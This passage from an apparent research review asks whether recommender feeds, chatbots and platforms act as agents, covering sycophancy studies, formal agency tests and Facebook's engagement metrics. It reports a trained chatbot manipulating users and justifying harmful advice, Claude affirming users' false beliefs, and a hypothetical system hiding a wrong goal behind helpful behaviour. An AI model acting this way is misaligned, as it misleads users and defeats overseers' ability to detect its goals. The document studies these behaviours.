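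It is less clear that the chatbot had a plan. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. But such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer. The training also accounted for only one or two steps ahead, and attempts to extend it to ten steps were too unstable to produce much more harm. In the therapy conversations, which lasted one step, the chatbot did not give up immediate reward for later reward. Flattery was rewarded immediately, because the person the chatbot was influencing also rated it. Short-sighted training therefore offers less protection with a chatbot than in the example of the two videos.

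### How real users rate disempowering conversations

The simulated users may have been unrealistic, but researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since looked for a similar pattern in real use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted a person as disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

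Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software, at under 1%. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of organized stalking. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word, and some of these people later regretted it.

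Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations by examining more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that someone had acted on Claude's words against their own values. But it was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and people who don't realize that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to rate it poorly.

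In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this is good evidence that an incentive is present, because training a chatbot to maximize these ratings would reward some disempowering conversations. It isn't evidence that Claude had learned to pursue the incentive. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers also tested a standard preference model, a program that scores answers during training. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the rate of disempowering answers hardly changed.

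Recent work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, gives another reason for caution. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, in which the models learn to imitate text and example answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings. They also found that putting a description of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points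 across 14 models, without further training.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), on the other hand, describes sycophancy as often becoming more pronounced after training on preferences, and traces this to flaws in human feedback that training magnifies. These findings are compatible, since training can amplify a tendency that it did not create. Yang and colleagues' models also learned from published datasets rather than ongoing ratings from their own users, so their result is limited evidence about a chatbot in a real feedback loop. But it does mean that nobody can infer from a chatbot's flattery alone that it learned to flatter because users rewarded it.

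### A short-sighted model in a loop that looks further ahead

The main objection to placing the agency in the model is that a short-sighted model can produce the same drift if the process around it rewards long-run results. Krueger and colleagues' selection step shows this on a small scale, and a platform that selects changes through experiments could have the same effect.

Retraining can do it too. Platforms increasingly train models to predict long-run results. *RecoMind* (2025) describes fully switching a recommender to training for long-term results as costly and risky, but cheaper methods can get some of the benefit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest used rewards for later engagement on several parts of the site, including a reward for getting people to use Pinterest for things beyond their established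 interests, and that engagement and retention improved. This approach rewards changes in what users do, which needn't be sinister, since people may be glad to find a new hobby.

The two-video example shows how retraining can turn such predictions into a long-run policy. Suppose a feed always shows gardening, apart from a few random videos, and its model, which chooses one video at a time, learns to predict the total clicks that will follow each choice. Opening with politics leads to only 0.7 clicks, because the feed then goes back to gardening. But in the data, people who have just seen a political video click on another one 90% of the time, so the retrained model starts showing them a second. Once the new data reflect this, opening with politics leads to 1.1 clicks, so after the next round of retraining the model opens with it.

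In that case, the loop put the policy into the model. In other cases, the model never acquires the policy. Suppose the model predicts only the next click, and each week the feed randomly shows a political video to 5% of the users who haven't yet seen one. After ten weeks, about 40% of the users will have acquired a taste for politics, and the model will be showing them political videos. The average click rate will have risen from 0.5 to about 0.66. No version of the model ever chose a video less likely to get an immediate click in order to change users' tastes, though someone who saw only the changing tastes and rising clicks might conclude that it was converting people on purpose. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) connects this kind of loop to research on "performative prediction", in which a model's predictions change the data that later models learn from.

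Many real feeds, such as Facebook Reels, also combine several models, so no single model could contain the whole policy. The case for locating agency in the model is much stronger for a chatbot, where one network generates the entire answer.

### Evidence that would separate the model from the loop

The most direct evidence would be a model sacrificing immediate clicks. A long-run model will sometimes show a video with a 0.2 chance of a click when one with a 0.5 chance is available, whereas a next-click model will do this only by mistake or at random. A platform could search its records for such choices and check whether they mainly involve users whose tastes are easy to change. It would have to exclude sacrifices that engineers built in deliberately, such as when Facebook promotes posts to encourage their creators to make more.

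A platform could also stop all retraining and experiments and run a fixed copy of the model on new users. If the copy kept making choices that lowered short-term results but improved later ones, the policy would be in the model. If the drift slowed or stopped without retraining, that would suggest the loop was producing it. Drift alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two, because even a fixed next-click model will follow tastes that change by accident.

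Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering through a comparison that can be made in a simulation. A recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change people's preferences. In the two-video example, showing politics twice would earn only 0.4 clicks in such a world, so the long-run model would show gardening instead. Its actual choice therefore depends on changing the user. Researchers would also have to run the comparison with selection between models switched off to find out whether training or selection had produced that choice.

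Researchers can already examine the internal activity of chatbot models. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in each model they studied that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model more or less sycophantic. This is evidence that the models themselves are disposed to agree with people, but that disposition is not the same as a goal of changing people.

Even a policy that is clearly in the model may not amount to agency. The cooperating learners in Krueger and colleagues' game had only one adjustable number, the probability of not cooperating. They cooperated out of something like habit and represented nothing about the future. The recommender that polarized its users is a much better candidate. It learned which way each user leaned, chose opposite articles for left-wing and right-wing users to get the same result, and relied on estimates of how many clicks would follow.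 It would be reasonable to call a real feed's model an agent if it made sacrifices in the same selective way, but if it pushed the same political videos at everyone, a habit left behind by selection would explain its behavior just as well.

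## Tests for whether a group of parts acts as one agent

Looking inside a single network cannot show whether a whole platform has a goal. Researchers have instead tried to make the intentional stance measurable by checking how much better they can predict a system if they assume it has a goal.

Daniel Dennett describes three stances for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we reason from its materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we reason from what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. In the intentional stance, we predict that it will do what a rational agent in its position would do. The intentional stance saves a great deal of effort when predicting a chess program's moves, but it adds nothing to the physics when predicting how a stone will fall.

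### The probability that a system is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by its response to each input, and an agent by a goal, assuming that it usually picks the best action for that goal. An observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal odds, watches the system, and updates by Bayes' rule:

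P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions.

Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device ("heat when the room is cold") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the room near 20 degrees"). The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent that wants to win than as a device, which would take an enormous list of numbers. This is true even if the network only reacts to the current board and never plans ahead.

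For example, a feed might have four kinds of video and show each of five viewers, who have different tastes, the kind they are most likely to click on. Under the device description, the feed's choice for each viewer is independent and equally likely to be any of the four kinds, so the probability of these five choices is (1/4)⁵, or 1/1,024. Under the agent description, the feed has one of four equally likely goals, such as clicks or comments, and an unknown error rate. If only the goal of clicks fits, the probability of the choices is about 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, where 1/6 is the chance of five correct choices averaged over all possible error rates. If the two descriptions were equally likely at the start, the probability that the feed is an agent is now about 98%.

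If the five viewers had identical tastes, the device description would need only one rule, "show gardening". By the same method, D would rise to 1/56 and the probability of an agent would fall to 70%, because a goal explains less when it covers fewer different situations.

The result depends on which devices the observer considers. If the observer allows every possible program, some of those programs will work out the best action for a goal, so the agent description could never do much better than the device description. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. They also accept that the answer depends on the observer, who may know more or less about the system.

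### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, there is cheese on one side, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. They imagine a range of mice that all want the cheese but differ in competence. Apart from how often it gets the cheese, each imaginary mouse behaves as randomly as possible, so that the model assumes nothing except the goal. They then find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one and compare its predictions with random guessing:

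score = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

In this formula, π_β(d | s) is the probability that an imaginary mouse with competence β makes decision d in situation s, n is the number of options, and E is the average over what the real mouse does. The imaginary mouse that best predicts the 80% mouse also finds the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0. This score is called "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy is a measure of randomness.

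A system scores 0 for goal-directedness towards any outcome it cannot influence. It also scores lower for an easy goal, because success is more likely to be luck. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the score for reaching it fell even though the agent still behaved perfectly. However, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. A thermostat wired backwards would therefore look as goal-directed as a working one, unless such cases were marked with a minus sign, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

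Sometimes researchers suspect that a system has a goal but don't know exactly what it is. For example, they may think a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. They can then search a class of goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. But the class must not include goals about the system's own actions, because any system with fixed responses would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

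A theorem in the same paper implies that if a feed's choices affect revenue only through watch time, the feed must score at least as highly for watch time as for revenue. We therefore cannot tell from the score whether the feed pursues watch time for its own sake or to increase revenue.

### Whether the system would adapt if the world changed

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices would probably change its prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only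 what a system actually does.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, a trained model whose weights no longer change is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. A recommender with fixed weights could still have a policy of changing people's tastes, and Kenton and colleagues would attribute that policy's goal to the training process.

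This definition can also reveal an influence that designers have overlooked. Tom Everitt and others proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers train it on past clicks, it will reflect how earlier recommendations changed people. If people had reacted differently, the user model and the new recommendations would be different too, so the recommender is still adapting to its influence on people.

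### When one agent can stand in for several

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies this way of thinking to groups. It treats a group as an agent if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that its joint actions rationally pursue a goal. This requirement is weaker than Pettit's because the group doesn't have to form judgments of its own.

One test starts from a causal game, a diagram in which arrows connect agents' decisions to the events that follow. Each agent has a utility function, which scores the outcomes. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy. For example, in a game about video recommendations, a click's mechanism is the viewer's chance of clicking on each kind of video. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected utility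 while all the other mechanisms stay fixed. Under this test, something is an agent with a given utility function if its policy is a best response whatever the other mechanisms are.

This definition is too broad. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy is a best response, so a stone would count as a perfectly rational agent that is indifferent between outcomes. That description makes no false predictions, but only because it rules nothing out. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the stone, but not a system that changes its behaviour for no reason, which would still qualify if every outcome had the same utility. A useful test also needs a utility function that rules out some behaviour.

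The next step is causal abstraction, which establishes when a simple causal model can replace a detailed one. It needs two translations. One turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as a million clicks into a click rate. The other turns changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change the translation covers,

P(summary of the detailed outcome, after the change) = P(simple outcome, after the translated change).

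Making a change and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as translating the change into the simple model and running that model.

The first example is the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Training only makes the critic more accurate and the actor better at following it, so neither part maximizes reward.

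Suppose going left brings a reward 30% of the time and going right 60% of the time. The critic predicts 0.3 and 0.6, and the actor goes right. If someone changes the environment so that left brings a reward 80% of the time, the critic's prediction for left rises to 0.8 and the actor switches to left. If the critic had been frozen, the actor would have kept going right.

Paul Christiano pointed out a puzzle about actor-critic systems. If we model the critic as the only agent, a standard analysis implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment, even though the system does influence its environment to get rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggested also modeling the actor and critic together as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this works in a one-step example, where a single agent that maximizes reward responds to every change in the environment exactly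 as the pair does.

Facebook Reels divides the work similarly. Some models predict viewers' reactions, and a formula weights those predictions and sorts videos by the result. If retraining keeps the predictions accurate, we could probably treat the models and formula as one agent that maximizes the weighted reactions, even though each model is trained only to reduce its own errors. That agent would consist entirely of software, and the viewers would be part of its environment.

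### Five countries vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is pollution by the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the total. The researchers reduced a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the equilibrium that the votes would produce.

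The simple model leaves out the citizens and treats each country as an agent with a utility function of the same form, with parameters A, B and D. A country's best response is then

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

A neural network learned from 1,000 simulated cases how changes in the citizens' preferences affect A/B. Its predictions of pollution were then tested on 500 new cases against a baseline that always predicted the outcome expected if preferences did not change.

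| Voting rule | Error treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country chooses the pollution that maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities. This sum has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the country fits the agent model exactly. The remaining 5% of the error comes from the learned translation, so these percentages don't measure degrees of agency. The result for median voting is more informative because the agent model wasn't guaranteed to fit.

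A random dictator is a citizen chosen by lot who decides for the whole country. After any single draw, the country behaves like an agent because it does what the dictator wants. But the next dictator may want something else, so the network cannot predict the outcome from the citizens' preferences alone. A company whose aims changed completely with each new chief executive would be hard to predict for the same reason.

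The baseline is weak because it predicts that nothing will change, which is easy to beat when the researchers keep changing things. The simulation shows that the agent model predicts well under two of the voting rules, but not that it predicts better than a non-agent model. A network that learned to predict pollution directly from citizens' preferences might do just as well. Orseau and colleagues' method includes this kind of comparison, and a test of a real platform should too.

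### Groups that cannot form an agent

One result, Proposition 16 in the paper, makes it possible to rule out a collective agent by examining its parts. It applies when every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. A group of parts is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model if it meets two conditions:

- the mechanisms of the parts never respond to any other mechanism, and
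- the simple model keeps all the information about the inputs on which the group acts.

The proof compares any two situations in the simple model. Each corresponds to a situation in the detailed model, and the parts follow the same rules in both situations. Since the simple model loses no information about the inputs, the group's rule must also be the same in both. A non-trivial agent's rule would differ between at least two situations.

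Parts with fixed rules can still react to events. For example, a thermostat with a fixed rule reacts to the temperature, but its rule doesn't change when someone replaces the heater.

The condition about inputs is necessary because a crude summary of them can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, a filter might delete half of all posts from new accounts and none from old ones, while a simple model of it records only the number of posts. If the share of posts from new accounts rises from 20% to 60%, the filter will delete 30% of all posts instead of 10%. In the model, it will seem to have become stricter, although its rule is the same.

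The proposition implies that no collection of frozen programs, however large, can form a non-trivial agent as long as the simple model keeps their inputs distinct. It does not rule out agency in a working feed, where retraining changes the ranker, viewers change their habits and engineers respond to the metrics. But parts that respond to one another do not necessarily form an agent, even if they share a goal.

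Whether a group forms an agent can depend on how its members reason about each other, as well as on what they want. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a game that we can picture as two teams choosing a video format. Both teams get 2 if they adopt the new format, 1 if they both keep the old one, and 0 if they choose differently. If both are using the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep it indefinitely. A single agent with the same utility would always choose the new format for both. If each team instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would switch, and we could model them as one agent.

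### Emergent goals and emergent capabilities

Jørgensen and colleagues are concerned that simple AI systems might accidentally combine into an agent with new goals and new capabilities. A group can gain either one without the other. It has an emergent capability if it can do something that none of its members can do alone, as when a termite colony builds a mound. It has an emergent goal if we can predict its behaviour better by assuming it has a goal that we wouldn't attribute to any of its members. The actor-critic has an emergent goal because the pair maximizes reward and neither part does.

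Combining programs can create a dangerous capability without creating a new goal. One program might plan chemistry experiments, a second predict how toxic a molecule is and a third work out how to make it. Someone who wanted a poison could use all three, even though none of the programs had a goal. A group of moderation bots could gradually push a site's users towards one political view while each bot did something simple, such as hiding posts that reduce engagement. That shift might be only a side effect, but it would be better evidence of an emergent goal if the bots found another way to produce it after someone blocked the first.

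When measuring goals, it is easy to confuse how much a system wants something with how able it is to get it. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may want it as much as a mouse that always finds it, but have a worse sense of smell. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a remedy from Everitt and others, who first measure a system's abilities and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

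### How to test a video feed

A detailed model of a feed would include the videos creators upload, the ranker's choices, viewers' reactions, and the changes engineers test and launch. Its mechanisms would include creators' habits, the ranker's weights, each kind of viewer's response to each kind of video, and the company's rule for launching changes. The one-agent model would have one decision (the mix of videos viewers see) and one goal (total watch time).

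Watching the feed under normal conditions wouldn't distinguish a model in which it maximizes watch time from other models. Suppose cooking videos hold the average viewer for 5 minutes, sports videos for 4 and political videos for 3, and the feed mostly shows cooking. The watch-time model predicts this, but so does a model in which the feed repeats whatever was popular last month.

The experimenters therefore have to change how viewers respond. They could add a pause to cooking videos that reduced the average viewing time to 3.5 minutes. The one-agent model predicts that the feed will move towards sports, and the other model predicts that it will keep showing cooking for a while. The experimenters could then remove the pause and repeat the test with other kinds of video. If a goal estimated from the first few changes also predicted how the feed responded to new ones, that would be good evidence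 for agency.

A change has to last long enough and affect enough people for the feed to adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that an agent knows about when it chooses a policy from later ones. If a pause lasted an afternoon or affected 1% of viewers, it might hardly alter the training data, and the ranker's failure to respond would show very little.

Several results would count against agency. A non-agent model trained on the same records might predict the feed's response to new changes as well as the agent model does. Researchers might have to assume a different goal after every change, as with the random dictators. Or copies of the feed, started under the same conditions, might settle on very different mixes of videos with very different watch times, as the copies of the MusicLab site did with songs.

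Experimenters could also find out which parts the agent needs by freezing them one at a time. If the feed stopped adapting when they froze the ranker, but not when they suspended the engineers' experiments, retraining would account for most of the adaptation. The one-agent model above treats viewers as part of the environment, whereas Cristianini and colleagues consider them part of the agent. To support their view, a model that included viewers would have to predict something that this one cannot, such as how viewers change their habits.

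The feed could pass the test and still be only a self-sustaining process. In the invented example of a platform that runs 200 experiments, the staff would have shipped different changes if viewers had reacted differently. An agent that maximized engagement would therefore be a good model of the platform, even though nothing in the process needed to represent a long-term goal. Critch's informal definition doesn't require such a representation either. Showing that the platform is an agent in the stronger sense would also require evidence about its internal organization, such as written targets that staff consult when they choose what to launch.

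A platform could run most of this test, but outsiders could not. They don't know when the ranker retrains, which experiments the company rejected or what rule it used to reject them. They also cannot change how millions of people respond to a type of video, and passive observation alone is not enough to calculate MacDermott and colleagues' score. Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X, but it measured how a feed changes people. A test for agency has to measure how changes in people's behavior affect the feed.

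Even a company with full access would have difficulty applying the theory, because Jørgensen and colleagues' models describe systems that have settled into an equilibrium, not the learning that leads there. A feed may never settle, because viewers, creators and the ranker keep adapting to one another, and systems that learn together can cycle.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

All these tests require someone to choose the variables and the boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency requires four arbitrary choices: where the system ends, which variables to use to trace the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a person holding a stick can be treated as one system or two, and a rock can be given the goal of convincing everyone that it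 is a rock. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this argument. If a model leaves out what a system is really optimizing, their method will label a cause of that missing variable as the goal instead.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, since the same behaviour may fit all three. The same problem arises for a feed that could be pursuing watch time, advertising revenue or daily visits, which usually rise together. They also point out that the calculations quickly become intractable when agents respond to one another. The calculations are already difficult for two mice that watch each other, and a platform has millions of users. Abstraction can reduce this problem by replacing many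 agents with a few, but someone still has to check that the simpler model matches what the many agents do.

A test that examines the system's internals might avoid depending on the observer's choices. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, a language model. The classifiers could distinguish versions of the model trained on feedback about one word or word fragment in each text from versions trained on feedback about all of them. Xu and Rivera consider the versions trained on sparser feedback closer to having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They argue that different networks can implement the same goal in too many ways. But their classifier received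 the networks' weights, not their activity, so its failure is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's approach.

Examining a system's internals is still useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system with the wrong goal may behave helpfully because doing so is useful to it. Tests based only on behaviour would miss such a goal until it led to different actions.

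*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. It sorts systems into three classes by how they process information and holds that only systems in the highest class can be agents. This test would exclude some systems, but a system in the highest class might still not be an agent.

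*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that the measures are relative but replies that they at least make the interpretation explicit, because the researchers state which goals they considered. It also acknowledges that a high score shows only that some goal fits the behaviour, not that this goal is the system's own. List goes further. He argues that if it is useful to treat something as an agent, that is evidence that it really is one, and he extends this argument to AI systems.

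The objection weakens the tests less than it may seem to. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame can agree on the measurement. Once researchers have fixed the boundary, the variables and the possible goals, a feed can fail the test, as the countries with random dictators did. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames. Researchers could therefore compare how well a model of the company alone and a model of the company with its users forecast the same events. If the forecasts were equally good, researchers would need a reason other than prediction, such as Pettit's stricter conditions, to call only one of the two systems the real agent.

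## Whether feedback loops resist reform

The test in the previous section requires freezing a feed's parts one at a time, which outsiders cannot do. But companies often change a part themselves, and we know from leaked documents and field experiments what happened next in some cases. With these cases, we can do a rougher test by checking whether the old outcome returns after someone changes a part and, if it does, whose actions bring it back.

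A loop has resisted reform only if the old outcome returns after a change, and even then we need to know how it returned. Managers can restore the old part, users can demand it back or work around the change, rivals can take customers from a company that reforms, and a trained model can reach the same result another way. Ordinary drift can also look like resistance, as it did on the invented platform with 200 experiments. So can a manager's refusal to make a change at all, but that is evidence only of what the manager wants, because there was no change for the loop to resist.

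### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case began in 2017, when Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less. They had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared they might eventually stop using the site. We know how the company responded because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021.

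In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over videos and articles from publishers. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that he cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In memos and training videos, staff also cited the fall in engagement, a reason he had stressed less in public.

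The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points to each kind of response. Engineers chose the point values in little more than a month, according to Rachel Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some people's posts got extra likes or comments to predict how much more those people would post. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. The software then multiplied the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

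Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points and a post with four long comments earned 120, whether the commenters congratulated the author or insulted each other. Even a long comment from a stranger was worth 9 points. Many survey respondents had put little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare earned at least five times as many points as a like.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when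 the comments under them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties adapted too. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from making half its posts negative to making 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using what worked. Some European parties said they had changed their policies to suit the platform, and many of those whose posts had become more negative worried about the effect on democracy.

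This is a real example of what Critch's Production Web describes hypothetically, a process that pushes its members towards a result they say they don't want. A party that stays positive while its rivals attack it loses its audience. The evidence is mostly the parties' own word, though, and they have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their insults. It also isn't resistance in the sense of the test, because publishers and parties responded to the new weights by producing something new that the designers hadn't wanted, rather than by restoring an old outcome.

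### What happened to the proposed repairs

Facebook's staff saw the problem early and proposed several repairs. Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace the longest argument, which was about the angry emoji, in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, and in 2018 it cut this to four. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. That July, staff began to circulate a proposal to count several reactions as one like or as nothing. Someone stopped the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by treating all emotions alike. The idea came back later that year and failed again.

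In 2020 further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, after staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

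The outcome changed once somebody changed the part, and the published accounts contain no sign that anything in the loop resisted. The 14 months between the proposal and the final cut were a delay inside the company.

Facebook was more explicit in refusing another fix. The formula boosted posts that were likely to draw comments or shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. Zuckerberg was willing to test this, but she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

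The company moved faster when MSI threatened usage of its app. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that optimizing for the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed would combine MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer a good way to get people to open the app more often.

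MSI therefore looks like a means to an end, which managers gave up quickly where it drove users away and slowly where it made politics nastier. This is what we would expect if the company is an agent that pursues a fixed goal by different means in different places. An individualist can reply that one man with a majority of the votes refused the change to reshares, and that his wishes are enough to explain the refusal. For that decision, the individualist's explanation is simpler because it doesn't need to attribute wishes to the company as well.

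The angry emoji fits neither account well. Removing it did not reduce activity, so a company set on engagement had no reason to keep it, and Merrill and Oremus name nobody who insisted on doing so. The delay looks more like ordinary caution in a large organisation that had not yet run the decisive test. Some of the caution may have been political. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin cite internal documents in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* as evidence that the company dropped some changes because of how conservatives would react. Facebook denied building and then withholding changes because of their likely effect on any one party.

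One apparent case of resistance was purely a matter of arithmetic. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half, but some of these posts stayed at the top of people's feeds. Anyone who saw only the feed might have thought it was protecting its most inflammatory posts. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. In 2019 a data scientist found that the scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts scored as much as a billion. The software would have had to halve a score of a billion 21 times to bring it down to about 480.

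Facebook publicly answered that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said that the company had tested MSI three times before the launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the narrower point from Facebook's own researchers that publishers and parties were changing what they posted because of the new weights.

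### Whether the changes lasted

Outside evidence on the 2018 change is indirect. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and examined what a sample of those pages had posted since 2012. The political share of the posts was 15.5% higher than a forecast from earlier trends in the year after the change, and 22.1% higher by the fourth year. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the number of non-political posts must have fallen.

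Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts, but their data cover what pages published, not what the feed displayed. A more direct reading is that non-political pages lost their audience and posted less. If so, this decline remained after Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji, because creators who have given up do not return as soon as Facebook corrects its formula. Zaman and colleagues warn that elections, the pandemic and overlapping changes to the ranking make the cause uncertain.

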